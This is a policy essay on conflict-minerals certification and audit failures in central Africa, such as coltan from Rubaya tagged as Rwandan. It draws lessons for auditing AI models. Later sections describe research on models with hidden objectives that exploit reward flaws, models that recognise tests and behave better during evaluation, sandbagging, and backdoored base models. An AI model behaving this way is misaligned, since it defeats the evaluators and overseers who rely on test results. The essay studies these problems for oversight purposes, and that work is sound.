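The best-known labelling scheme for tin, tantalum and tungsten in central Africa is ITSCI, which industry set up around 2010. It uses what the GAO calls a "bag-and-tag" process. At a mine that inspectors have approved, someone puts the ore in a sack and attaches a tag with a unique number. The documents stay with the sack until export, so a buyer can look up the mine. In Rwanda, government officials are supposed to attach the tags. ITSCI hands out the tags every two weeks, in numbers based on how much ore each mine could plausibly produce. It also records incidents, such as missing tags or armed men at a mine, and warns its members about them.

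Tagging is most vulnerable when someone attaches the tag to the sack. If an official sells spare tags to a smuggler, the smuggled ore will carry a real mine's number, and nobody further along the chain can tell it from properly tagged ore.

Smelters have a separate check, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), which the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) runs. An RMAP auditor examines how a smelter vets its suppliers and whether its records support what it says about its ore:

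1. The smelter fills in a summary of its purchases and sends it to the auditor at least 14 days before the visit.
2. The auditor picks a sample of transactions. As the Responsible Minerals Initiative explains in its instructions to smelters, the smelter learns half of the sample in advance and the other half during the visit, which makes it harder to tidy up the paperwork.
3. The auditor spends between one and five days at the smelter.
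4. If the smelter passes, RMI puts it on a public list. According to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *What is the audit frequency*, most smelters repeat the audit every year, and some lower-risk ones every three years.

Manufacturers then compare the list with the smelters in their own supply chains. The GAO estimated that 79% of the companies that filed conflict-minerals reports in 2023 used data from RMAP or a similar programme.

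### What the companies found out

Most of those companies still couldn't say where their metals came from. The GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings, so its estimates are accurate to within about 10 percentage points. About 63% of companies reached a preliminary view on the country of origin, up from 49% in 2015, and 94% of them went on to full due diligence. Of that group, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, 33% concluded that they might have, and none could rule it out.

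Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. They may all have been correct, but a company with worrying evidence could also say that it couldn't tell, and the filings don't show whether any company did this.

Much of the difficulty comes from the questionnaires that companies send to their suppliers. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers and be several steps away from the nearest smelter. Among companies that sent questionnaires, 42% did not get all of them back, and 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers listed the smelters for everything they make, including products the customer had never bought. Smelters also regard their sources as trade secrets, so an audit programme may tell a manufacturer that a smelter buys from "high-risk"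 countries but not which ones.

Companies now rarely submit the independent audit set out in the original American rule. Since the 2014 court ruling on labels, SEC staff have expected an audit only from companies that choose to call a product "DRC conflict free". No company in the GAO's sample used that label, and only seven of all 1,017 companies submitted an audit in 2023.

The National Law Review reports that in April 2017 the staff went further and decided not to pursue companies that skipped the rule's due diligence altogether, because the court case had left legal uncertainty. The SEC's commissioners could still take action, but some people in the industry told the GAO that companies had concluded the commissioners would not.

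### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in the eastern DRC, produce coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, and meet about 15% of the world's demand for the metal. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, captured them in April 2024. Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (June 2026), a campaign group's investigation, cites a UN estimate that M23 has since made about $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan. ITSCI had stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, so its tags should not have appeared on coltan from the area after that.

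Global Witness found that traders were taking the coltan across the border to Rwanda, where it was tagged as Rwandan ore. Four traders who sold smuggled coltan to ITSCI members said this happened to theirs. One said exporters in Kigali, the Rwandan capital, put the tags on themselves. Another said he could call the mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed. When a researcher posed as a trader from Rubaya, two exporters offered to buy the coltan and help get it over the border. Seven companies exported about 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness says it has direct evidence that at least five of them bought coltan from Rubaya.

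The trade figures are consistent with this. Rwanda's official coltan exports grew more than 2.5 times between 2021 and 2025. In September 2026, Amnesty International also accused M23 of trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda, in a statement carried in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

Eight smelters, six of them in China, processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported. All eight passed an RMAP assessment in 2024 or 2025. Global Witness believes at least four had probably processed coltan from Rubaya, though not always in the period the auditors examined.

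Its explanation for the missed coltan is persuasive. An RMAP auditor is supposed to consider whether a mine could have produced the ore that a smelter bought from it. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month but sells 8 tonnes to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees 8 tonnes from a mine that can produce 10, and has no reason to object. The mine has sold 24 tonnes, so at least 14 must have come from somewhere else, but smelters and their auditors usually don't know who else buys from the mine.

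Laboratory tests could help check where ore came from before it reaches the smelter. German scientists have developed an "analytical fingerprint" test that compares the chemistry of a sample with that of ore from known mines. An expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test and has questioned its reliability.

### The replies, and what the European Union decided

RMI responded on the day the report came out. It argues in the *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) that a few shipping records can't show where or when ore was mined. Its auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter. RMI also told Global Witness of at least one shipment that had spent more than a year in a warehouse before reaching a smelter, so coltan exported in 2024 might not come up in an audit until 2026. This is a fair point about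 individual shipments, but it doesn't address the problem of the mine with three customers, although RMI says it is now looking at ways to use broader trade data.

ITSCI replied more sharply, objecting that Global Witness had not linked any identified shipment to the financing of conflict. It denied that Rwandan officials get unlimited tags, and said it had suspended four of the exporters named in the report and one the report did not mention. Global Witness had counted 70 incidents in 2025 involving misuse of tags or implausible amounts of ore. ITSCI put the number at 184, of which 44 were high risk, and presented them as a sign that its monitoring works.

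ITSCI's best evidence is that ITSCI-tagged coltan exports from Rwanda fell by 13% in 2025, to 2,038 tonnes, while other countries reported importing 3,264 tonnes of Rwandan coltan. In a separate statement on the trade data, ITSCI argues that the growth in exports must have happened outside its scheme. This is convincing for 2025, and some suspended exporters did move to a competing scheme, Better Mining, which denies tagging coltan linked to the conflict. But in 2024, when M23 took the mines, ITSCI-tagged exports made up nearly all of Rwanda's official coltan exports and rose by almost exactly as much.

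The traders' accounts are hard to dismiss, since they were describing their own smuggling, but they don't show how many tonnes received false tags. ITSCI has records from individual mines that might help settle this, but it refused to give them to Global Witness, citing confidentiality. ITSCI is right that nobody has traced a particular sack from Rubaya to a particular smelter, but an outsider could hardly do so without those records, especially once an exporter has mixed the sack's contents with local ore.

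More disclosure would make suppliers' claims easier to check. In Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency* (2026), nine civil society groups note that the London Bullion Market Association now requires gold refiners to name their suppliers in high-risk places, and they ask RMI to consider a similar requirement. If smelters also published how much they buy from each supplier, anyone could add up a mine's sales.

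On 16 October 2025, while M23 still held Rubaya, RMAP became the first scheme that the European Union recognised under its conflict-minerals regulation. According to the European Commission's *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025), mineral importers can rely on RMAP to show that they meet their obligations.

The approval is based on an older assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2071* (2025) records that RMI applied in 2019 and that the Commission found the scheme inadequate in January 2022. RMI applied again, and the Commission drafted a favourable report in March 2023. That was more than a year before M23 captured the mines, and the decision does not mention Rubaya.

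Recognition is also limited to smelters and refiners that import ore into the European Union themselves. A company importing finished metal from an approved smelter can't rely exclusively on RMAP, according to *EU formally recognises first supply chain due diligence scheme*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters.

Companies can easily overlook these limits. The research institute IPIS (2024) warned that importers and officials might rely on industry schemes alone and give less weight to journalists, campaigners and people living near the mines. ITSCI points out that RMAP's standard includes a disclaimer that the standard does not determine whether a smelter's material is conflict-free. But when Global Witness asked Samsung about a Chinese smelter that had bought from one of the suspect exporters, Samsung said it had no concerns and referred to the smelter's RMI audit.

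### How much a false label matters

A few bad tags might not matter if most certified ore came from safe mines. *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?* (Chang and Christensen, 2024) cites a 2019 survey that found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. If every mine sold the same amount and every label were correct, certified ore would have a 10% chance of coming from a mine with an armed group present.

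Suppose half of the ore sold as certified comes from uncertified mines. The buyer's risk is then 25%, the average of 10% and 40%. The certified mines are as safe as before, but the buyer has lost half the benefit of choosing them.

The problem could be worse, because smugglers in Rubaya take ore from mines that an armed group controls rather than from uncertified mines at random.

| Share of "certified" ore with a false label | Risk if it comes from typical uncertified mines | Risk if it all comes from mines that armed groups hold |
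|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| A quarter | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Half | 25% | 55% |

At the bottom right, the buyer would be better off buying uncertified ore, at 40%. Nobody knows the real share of false labels. The survey figure of 10% may also be too low because of how inspectors work. They look for armed men, read old documents and interview local people, and with these methods a group that quietly taxes miners is harder to spot than one that robs them.

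### What happens when somebody else pays the auditor

Smelters pay for their own RMAP audits, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *What is the cost of a RMAP audit?*. An auditor who wants to be hired again may hesitate to upset the company that pays. An experiment in India measured how much this conflict of interest can matter.

In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to get a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, they changed several things at once:

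- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it didn't. The factories also reduced their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they expected auditors to report high emissions.

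This is strong evidence because, unlike the minerals studies, it includes a control group and a direct measure of the truth. The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which of them caused most of the effect.

RMAP is somewhere between the two systems. The smelter pays for the audit, but the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) approves the auditors and screens them for conflicts of interest, according to its *How are audit firms/auditors selected?*. RMI also manages the scheduling, finances and quality control, according to its *RMI Assessments Introduction*. Smelters can still leave, and some have. Tin smelters also have a competing audit, which the International Tin Association has kept going in 2026 "to maintain audit choice". Competition may keep prices down, but it also lets a smelter look for the less demanding auditor.

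Better incentives would not have been enough to catch the coltan from Rubaya, though. An honest auditor in Gujarat could measure pollution directly by putting an instrument in the chimney, but one at a Chinese smelter can check only that smelter's paperwork, and other smelters hold the rest of the records.

### What an AI auditor could check

Training an AI model resembles smelting in that it blends material from many sources, and nobody can reliably trace those sources from the result. Statistical tests can sometimes identify the model that another was derived from, but an auditor can't work backwards from a model's parameters to a list of the documents that shaped it. Unlike smelting, training can be recorded automatically at every step by the developer. An auditor can also test how the finished model behaves, whereas testing a tantalum capacitor can't reveal who taxed the miners.

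Chips are the easiest thing to check. An inspector can walk through a data centre, count them and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. This establishes how much computing power a company has, and so the largest model it could have trained in a given time, but not what it used the chips for. If a developer rents from three cloud providers, each provider sees only its own part of the total, just as each smelter sees only its own purchases from a mine. A regulator could work out the total by collecting the figures from all three.

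Training records are harder to check, but an auditor can test them by repeating part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe one method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives them to the auditor, along with the code and data. The auditor picks one copy, repeats the next interval of training from it, and checks that the result is very close to the next saved copy. If the developer secretly used different data, the two should not match.

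The auditor can't afford to repeat the whole training run. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 10 of them at random. If the developer falsified the data in 200 intervals, the auditor has about an 89% chance of hitting at least one. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 1%. This method is therefore much better at catching a developer that lies about much of its data than at finding a small, dangerous addition. Even repeating every interval wouldn't expose a poisoned document that the developer never noticed, because the document would be part of the declared data.

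The records become much more useful when an auditor can combine them with tests of the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, and asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no training data, did not. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, but the result is a good argument for letting auditors see what suppliers have provided.

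### When the model suspects a test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, a problem with no equivalent in the minerals trade. Recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

If a model often identifies its situation as a possible test, good audit results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. The model may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the auditor can't assume that it does.

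Researchers have one partial remedy for models that can tell they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggests that recognising a test can improve a model's results, and that an auditor might be able to correct for this. But the auditor would need access to the model's internal workings, and couldn't be sure of having found every relevant pattern.

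The problem is less serious for tests of what a model can do. If a model writes working code to break into a computer, it has that ability whether or not it suspected a test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be holding back. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a finding that a model has a dangerous ability than in a finding that it lacks one or would never use it.

### Who chooses the AI auditor

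Outside evaluators of AI models depend heavily on the companies whose models they evaluate. The nonprofit METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and got unusually good access, including to the model's reasoning. METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the findings, but readers of an audit would want to know that the company could not have changed them.

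Existing rules leave most decisions about outside evaluation to developers. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies with the most capable models to appoint independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

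In *Third-party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose audits in which an independent reviewer would determine whether a company was following its own published safety framework. They discuss who could do the work, what the reviewer should see and how much the public should learn. These audits would make it harder for a company to promise tests and then skip them. But they would have the same limitation as the American minerals audit, because a company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

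In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against wider standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help customers avoid Samsung's apparent mistake of treating a pass as proof of things the auditor had not examined.

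A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators to developers at random, paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Few people can do this work, so random assignment might sometimes pick an evaluator who used to work for the developer or hopes to.

Changing how evaluators are paid would also not free them from pressure entirely, because even those who take no money from a developer need its permission to examine its next model before release, and a harsh report could put that permission at risk. The regulator would have to give evaluators a legal right of access as well as a fee.

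## Whether disclosure is enough to change what firms do

A buyer who reads an honest audit report still needs a reason to turn down a hazardous input that is cheap and works well. Laws on minerals and forced labour are meant to give buyers that reason, and they differ most in how they treat a company that can't find out where its inputs came from. Companies reporting under the American minerals rule have usually been unable to find out.

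| Law | What the company must do | If it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict-minerals rule | Inquire and publish the findings | It reports that it couldn't tell and may keep buying |
| EU minerals regulation | Manage risks, arrange an audit and answer to a national authority | It must keep working to reduce the risk, and the authority may ask for evidence |
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Prove that suspect goods have no link to forced labour | Customs keeps the goods out |

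### Whether markets punish a bad report

The American minerals rule does not penalize a company for reporting that its tin may have funded a militia. The rule's sponsors in Congress hoped that consumers and investors would react to the reports. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023) tested whether they did.

Maciá sorted 3,834 filings from 2014 to 2016 by how likely it seemed that the company's minerals had supported the conflict. Low-risk companies reported no reason to think their minerals came from the region, or had traced the ones that did to certified sources. High-risk companies had signs that some minerals came from the region and couldn't show that the mines or smelters were conflict-free. The remaining filings were unclear. Maciá then looked for two kinds of reaction:

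- **Share prices.** Maciá compared each company's share price around the filing date with the price that general market movements would have predicted. Returns were about 0.5% higher than predicted for high-risk filings and 1% lower for low-risk ones.
- **Revenue.** Maciá compared each company's revenue with its own average, adjusting for the season and for acquisitions. A low-risk filing was associated with a 2.6% drop in revenue in the following quarter. A high-risk filing made no statistically significant difference, although the article's abstract credits high-risk companies with higher revenue.

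Maciá suggests that people may take an admission of risk as a sign of honesty, and doubt a company that claims to have none. This may be true of some investors, but probably too few shoppers read SEC filings to cut a company's revenue by 2.6%. Companies with low-risk filings may have differed from the others in ways Maciá did not measure. The safer conclusion is that Maciá found no sign of markets punishing the companies with the worst reports.

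The share of high-risk companies also grew over the three years. Most of the companies that changed groups left the unclear group, probably because they had learned more about their suppliers. The rule therefore seems to have produced some information but not much pressure to change.

The results were different for a smaller group of large companies in the most exposed industries. A non-profit, the Responsible Sourcing Network, scored 51 companies in 2014 and 202 in 2016. The scores were out of 100 and were based mainly on how hard the companies were trying to find and reduce risks. Maciá found that each extra point was associated with 2.7% more quarterly revenue. If better scores caused the increase, a ten-point improvement would raise revenue by about 30%, which is far too much to be plausible. But the result is still consistent with customers responding when someone else reads the reports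 for them.

Baik and colleagues found that public attention moved companies towards certified smelters. This is compatible with Maciá's results, because a company may change smelters to avoid bad publicity even if that publicity would not have lowered its share price. A list of certified smelters also shows the company which ones it could switch to.

### What supervision added in Europe

European importers have to satisfy a national authority as well as the public. In its September 2024 review, the European Commission found that these authorities had started slowly. By June 2023, 22 of the 27 member states had submitted reports, and 12 of those had begun or planned checks on importers. Poland had not yet passed the legislation it needed to carry out checks. Some countries had no importers to check because none exceeded the volume thresholds.

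The authorities that did check found incomplete audits, missing information about how companies managed risk, and import volumes that didn't match customs records. In most checks on importers that belonged to an industry scheme, the importer couldn't provide the minerals' country of origin. Smaller member states said they lacked the staff to enforce the regulation, and the EU had too few qualified auditors.

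The Commission could not attribute any clear effect in the producing countries directly to the regulation. Few of the people its researchers interviewed in the DRC had heard of it, although they knew about the OECD's guidance and the American rule. The review was early, based on research up to the first half of 2023, so we can't judge from it what a well-staffed authority might achieve.

IPIS's *EU acknowledges shortcomings of Conflict Minerals Regulation* is harsher, describing the regulation's impact as almost negligible. It draws on the institute's 2023 study with the peace organisation PAX. National authorities have interpreted the rules differently, and only some publish the names of the companies covered. IPIS wants every member state to publish them, which would let campaigners and journalists do some of the checking.

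IPIS also disputes the Commission's figure that only 0.04% of the EU's tantalum imports in 2023 came directly from countries with areas on the EU's indicative risk list. IPIS considers this evidently wrong because most coltan comes from the DRC or Rwanda. The low figure may be partly correct, since Rwanda is not on the list and much of the ore goes to smelters in Asia first. However, the Commission leaves the DRC out of its list of risky tantalum sources, but reports elsewhere in the review that the EU took 7% of the DRC's tantalum exports in 2022. If officials can't tell where the metal comes from, they will struggle to challenge an importer who misstates its origin.

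The Commission decided not to add minerals or change the thresholds. Its main change since then has been to recognise RMAP, the smelter audit scheme, in October 2025. That should make compliance easier, but it doesn't give the national authorities more inspectors.

### What happens when customs stops the goods

Congress used a much stronger approach for Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have put Uyghurs and other minorities into forced labour. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, presumes that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, and bars those goods from the United States. To rebut the presumption, an importer needs "clear and convincing evidence", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). An importer can also argue that the presumption doesn't apply,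 by tracing the product's inputs to other places and unlisted companies.

In a 2026 letter, members of Congress argue that a presumption is necessary because nobody can carry out independent, trustworthy audits of working conditions in China. A company that couldn't get such an audit could report under a disclosure law that it didn't know the conditions, but under the Uyghur Act it would lose the shipment.

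From June 2022 to July 2025, US customs detained 16,755 shipments worth $3.69 billion. It refused entry to 10,274 and released 5,783, or about 35%, after review, according to figures reported by Parks, a former chair of the American Association of Exporters and Importers. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, the release rate was about 6.5%, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The public data do not show how many shipments were released because importers rebutted the presumption and how many because the goods were found to have no link to Xinjiang.

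Recent figures for stopped shipments are hard to compare with earlier ones because U.S. Customs and Border Protection has changed how it counts them. Its *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* announced the new method in January 2026. Santos, Rock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* that a delivery of shirts, dresses and trousers now counts as three shipments instead of one. For the 2025 fiscal year, this raises the number of stopped shipments from 7,423 to 22,398 and lowers the share refused entry from 83% to less than half. A refusal also doesn't prove forced labour, because some importers may have abandoned low-value shipments to avoid the paperwork.

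The threat depends on enforcement, which has varied widely. Customs stopped less than a quarter as many shipments from April to August 2025 as in the previous five months, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Congressional Inquiry Concerning UFLPA Enforcement* (2026). In July 2025 it stopped only 14. The government added no companies to its list between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, when it added 43. This brought the total to 187, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *DHS Adds 43 Entities to the UFLPA Entity List* (2026). Members of Congress understood that hundreds more cases were awaiting approval.

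### Whether suppliers changed

CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* gives the most detailed account of how companies responded. It supports the law and relies mostly on individual industries, without a control group, but some of its examples are persuasive.

One case nearly separates the effect of information from the effect of the presumption. In 2022 researchers revealed that a German carmaker's supply chain included a Chinese parts manufacturer involved in state-imposed labour transfers. In December 2023 the US government put the manufacturer on its list. The carmaker reported the problem to US customs only after the listing, and asked to keep its cars in port while it replaced the part. The information had been public for about a year, but the listing meant the carmaker could lose its shipments.

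Tests of tomato paste also suggest that the law made a difference. The BBC found Chinese tomatoes in paste sold as Italian in Britain and the EU, and traced them to Xinjiang. It found none in the Italian paste it tested in the United States. Companies appear to have kept Xinjiang tomatoes out of the American market while continuing to sell them elsewhere.

Solar manufacturers did something similar. Market researchers at Bernreuter Research, writing for CSIS, reported that the leading Chinese panel makers set up separate production lines for panels they export to the United States. These lines use polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, from outside China. Bernreuter also reported that Xinjiang's share of world production capacity for solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8% in 2025. But at an earlier stage of production, Xinjiang's share of China's metallurgical-grade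 silicon rose to 53%.

Some of the change in the solar industry may be due to American subsidies for producing elsewhere, which the government has since decided to end. Importers could also avoid the full cost of a detention by re-exporting the shipment to another country. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45% of companies that had had a shipment stopped said they had done this.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the presumption changed what companies sent to the United States, but much weaker on whether suppliers stopped using forced labour. Chinese government reports suggest that state agencies carried out about 3 million labour transfers in 2023, more than the year before. CSIS cautions that researchers can't safely interview workers in Xinjiang to find out what the law has done for them.

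### A reason to refuse a hazardous model

Disclosure might be enough when the hazard threatens the buyer itself. A bookkeeping company that learns of a backdoor in its base model will probably want to replace the model even if the law doesn't require it.

The buyer has much less reason to care if the model is good at bookkeeping but could also help strangers carry out cyberattacks. Maciá's results give little reason to expect customers to leave if the developer had to publish this. A campaign group or ratings organisation could add some pressure by comparing companies, but it would need to score how well they had looked for problems as well as what they found. In Maciá's data, companies with low-risk filings scored 22 points lower for their efforts, which suggests that many had found nothing because they hadn't looked hard. Similarly, an AI developer that never tests for dangerous abilities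 can publish a reassuring report.

A supervised duty would require the company to assess the model, decide how to handle the risks and show an official its reasons. This might persuade a careful company to choose another model. But European experience suggests the official would need technical staff and a reliable way to check which model the company was using. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also rely on national authorities, so a weak check in one member state could let a product with a compromised component into the whole EU market.

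A presumption against listed models would give buyers the strongest reason to refuse them, because buyers couldn't lawfully use a listed model until someone had proved it acceptable. The presumption would be hard to enforce at the border, because customs can hold a container at a port but can't intercept an open-weight model that a buyer downloads. A government could instead place the duty on cloud providers, websites that host models, or companies that sell finished AI products. The government could also refuse to buy products based on listed models.

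The loss of sales may matter less to AI developers than to Xinjiang's manufacturers. A developer that gives its model away loses no revenue when someone declines to download it, although it may lose paying customers for its online service. Developers could also copy the solar industry by offering a clean model in the regulated market and the original elsewhere. That would protect local buyers from a backdoor but much less from cyberattacks, since an attacker abroad could use the original model against them.

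### What could rebut a presumption about a model

Enforcement of the Uyghur Act depends on where a product came from, which importers can sometimes prove with records. Customs also has three laboratories that test a material's isotopes, slightly different forms of the same chemical element, for signs of its origin. The closest equivalent for AI would be a presumption against every model descended from a listed base model.

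A developer could rebut that presumption by letting an examiner compare the two models' parameters. A test like Zhu and colleagues' could work well for ordinary descendants, but it could miss a model trained only on the listed model's outputs. To rule out such training, the developer would have to produce its training records and let an auditor spot-check them.

If the model does descend from the listed one, the developer would have to show that it had removed the hazard. For a backdoor, this is possible if investigators know the trigger and can test whether it still works. If they don't know the trigger, requiring "clear and convincing" proof would in effect ban the model, and the developer would do best to start again from another base model, as the carmaker did when it replaced its part.

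Evidence about dangerous abilities would be incomplete too. Even if a model isn't holding back when it fails a hacking test, a little extra training may restore the ability. Independent evaluators would have to try that training themselves before the failed test could count as a rebuttal.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by asking for facts that a developer can prove, much as the foundry rule relies on transistor counts. They might require complete training records and a report from an evaluator with full access to the model. Developers could then no longer benefit from not having looked for problems, although meeting these conditions wouldn't prove a model safe.

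One review could serve every buyer of the same base model. Customs is trying a similar system that lets importers validate a supply chain before the goods arrive, though as far as Santos and colleagues know, only some ports accept it so far. For AI, buyers could check a model's hash to confirm that they have the approved file. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the law would have to specify which fine-tuned versions need a new review.

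The government would have to update its list much faster than it has under the Uyghur Act, since developers can release several new models in 18 months. It would also need to defend its decisions. In September 2025, the US Court of International Trade overturned a forced-labour finding that customs had made against Kingtom Aluminio under an older law, because customs had not adequately explained how the facts supported its conclusion. If the government listed a model because of a backdoor, it would have to give the developer enough evidence to contest the decision without telling attackers how to use the backdoor.

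## Whether firms improve their suppliers or leave them

A company that wants to keep militia-funded ore out of its products can help its suppliers show where their ore comes from, or it can buy from another part of the world, which is often cheaper.

Suppose a tin buyer gets ore from ten mines in one region and saves $5,000 a year on each compared with buying elsewhere. One mine pays a militia, but the buyer doesn't know which. Investigating the mines would cost $8,000 a year each, or $80,000 for all ten, while the nine honest mines save the buyer only $45,000. A careful buyer therefore leaves the region, and the honest mines lose a customer. If ten such buyers split the cost of investigating all ten mines, each would pay $8,000 a year and could afford to stay.

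The American minerals rule makes leaving even more attractive, because a company whose metal comes from outside central Africa only has to file a short form. Parker and Vadheim (2014) argue in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed* that avoiding the whole region was the easiest way for companies to report that they were conflict-free. Many companies did so after July 2010, although the Congolese government had already disrupted the trade.

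### How the trade stopped

The Dodd-Frank Act became law on 21 July 2010. On 11 September President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining (mining with hand tools) in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. He lifted the ban on 10 March 2011. Three weeks later, large electronics companies began refusing metal from smelters that couldn't show their ore had not funded the conflict.

According to an analysis from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Malaysia Smelting Corporation had been buying up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin. It then stopped buying from the country because it couldn't guarantee that all its ore would carry tags. According to the same analysis, only three of the 25 exporters in Goma, the capital of North Kivu, were still operating, and they sold mainly to Chinese companies. Parker and Vadheim report that Chinese buyers paid up to 80% less than the world price.

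These buyers were also less careful than the ones who had left. The UN Group of Experts' *Letter dated 29 November 2011 from the Chair* (2011) reports that the buyers did not ask for tags or evidence of due diligence. The experts had evidence that the three exporters' purchases financed armed groups and criminal networks within the Congolese army.

Before the ban, an estimated 710,000 to 860,000 people worked as artisanal miners in the five eastern provinces. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2022) conclude in *More legislation, more violence* that hundreds of thousands of miners lost their livelihoods. Local activists gave the Center for Global Development a figure of 1 to 2 million for the whole mining sector, which seems high unless it includes many traders and porters. Families could no longer pay for school or medical treatment. Remote towns such as Shabunda lost the planes that had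 collected ore and brought in salt, fuel and candles.

### Was it the law or the ban?

Supporters of the law tend to blame the ban. Callaway (2018) points out in *Study Finds Reliance on Outdated Data Leads to Exaggeration of Negative Impacts* that the ban came before the SEC had finished its rule. She was writing for the Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law. She accepts that confusion about the law also led some companies to avoid the region. Official tin exports from North Kivu help to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of companies avoiding the region.

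| Period | What was stopping the trade | Official tin exports from North Kivu |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 to March 2011 | The government's ban | Zero |
| Rest of March 2011 | Nothing formal | Traders shipped their stockpiles |
| From April 2011 | The companies' refusal | Down by about 90% |

The ban can explain the first collapse but not most of the second, which came after the ban had ended. Zingg Wimmer and Hilgert (2011), in their study of the country's main tin mine, *Bisie. A one-year snapshot of the DRC's principal cassiterite mine*, also report that a "de facto embargo" followed as soon as the government lifted the ban.

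It is harder to say how far the American law caused either the companies' refusal to buy Congolese minerals or the ban. The law did not forbid companies to buy the minerals, so the Congo Research Group's *Addendum to Conflict Minerals' Optimism* (2011) calls their refusal "an aggressive interpretation of the US legislation" and attributes the ban to the Congolese presidency. The Center for Global Development considers it obvious that President Kabila would not have imposed the ban without the law, but admits that his reasons are unknown.

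The law is much more strongly linked to the companies' refusal than to the ban. The SEC's rule was due by April 2011, the month the refusal began. People in the industry also told Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026, *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*) that companies had started preparing before the rule was finished. The law probably caused most of the refusal and may have contributed to the ban.

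The ban was a poor way to get armed men out of mining. The UN experts found that mining continued in several areas during the ban, often under the control of soldiers or armed groups. Global Witness concluded in its investigation *Congo's minerals trade in the balance* (2011) that senior military commanders appeared to have gained the most from the ban.

### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, tried to measure how the lost trade affected people's health. They studied 7,697 infants born in the eastern provinces between 2007 and 2012, using a 2013–14 survey in which Congolese women listed their children's births and deaths.

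The villages most exposed to the boycott were within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine and inside the "policy zone", which covered the three provinces under the ban and the places on a US government map of conflict mines. The researchers compared them with villages near the same kinds of mine but outside the zone, and with villages inside the zone but far from such mines. Using both comparisons should separate the boycott's effect from changes that affected the whole zone or mining villages everywhere.

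Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the exposed villages died in their first year. Parker and colleagues estimate that the law and the events that followed it added 86 deaths per 1,000, an increase of 143%.

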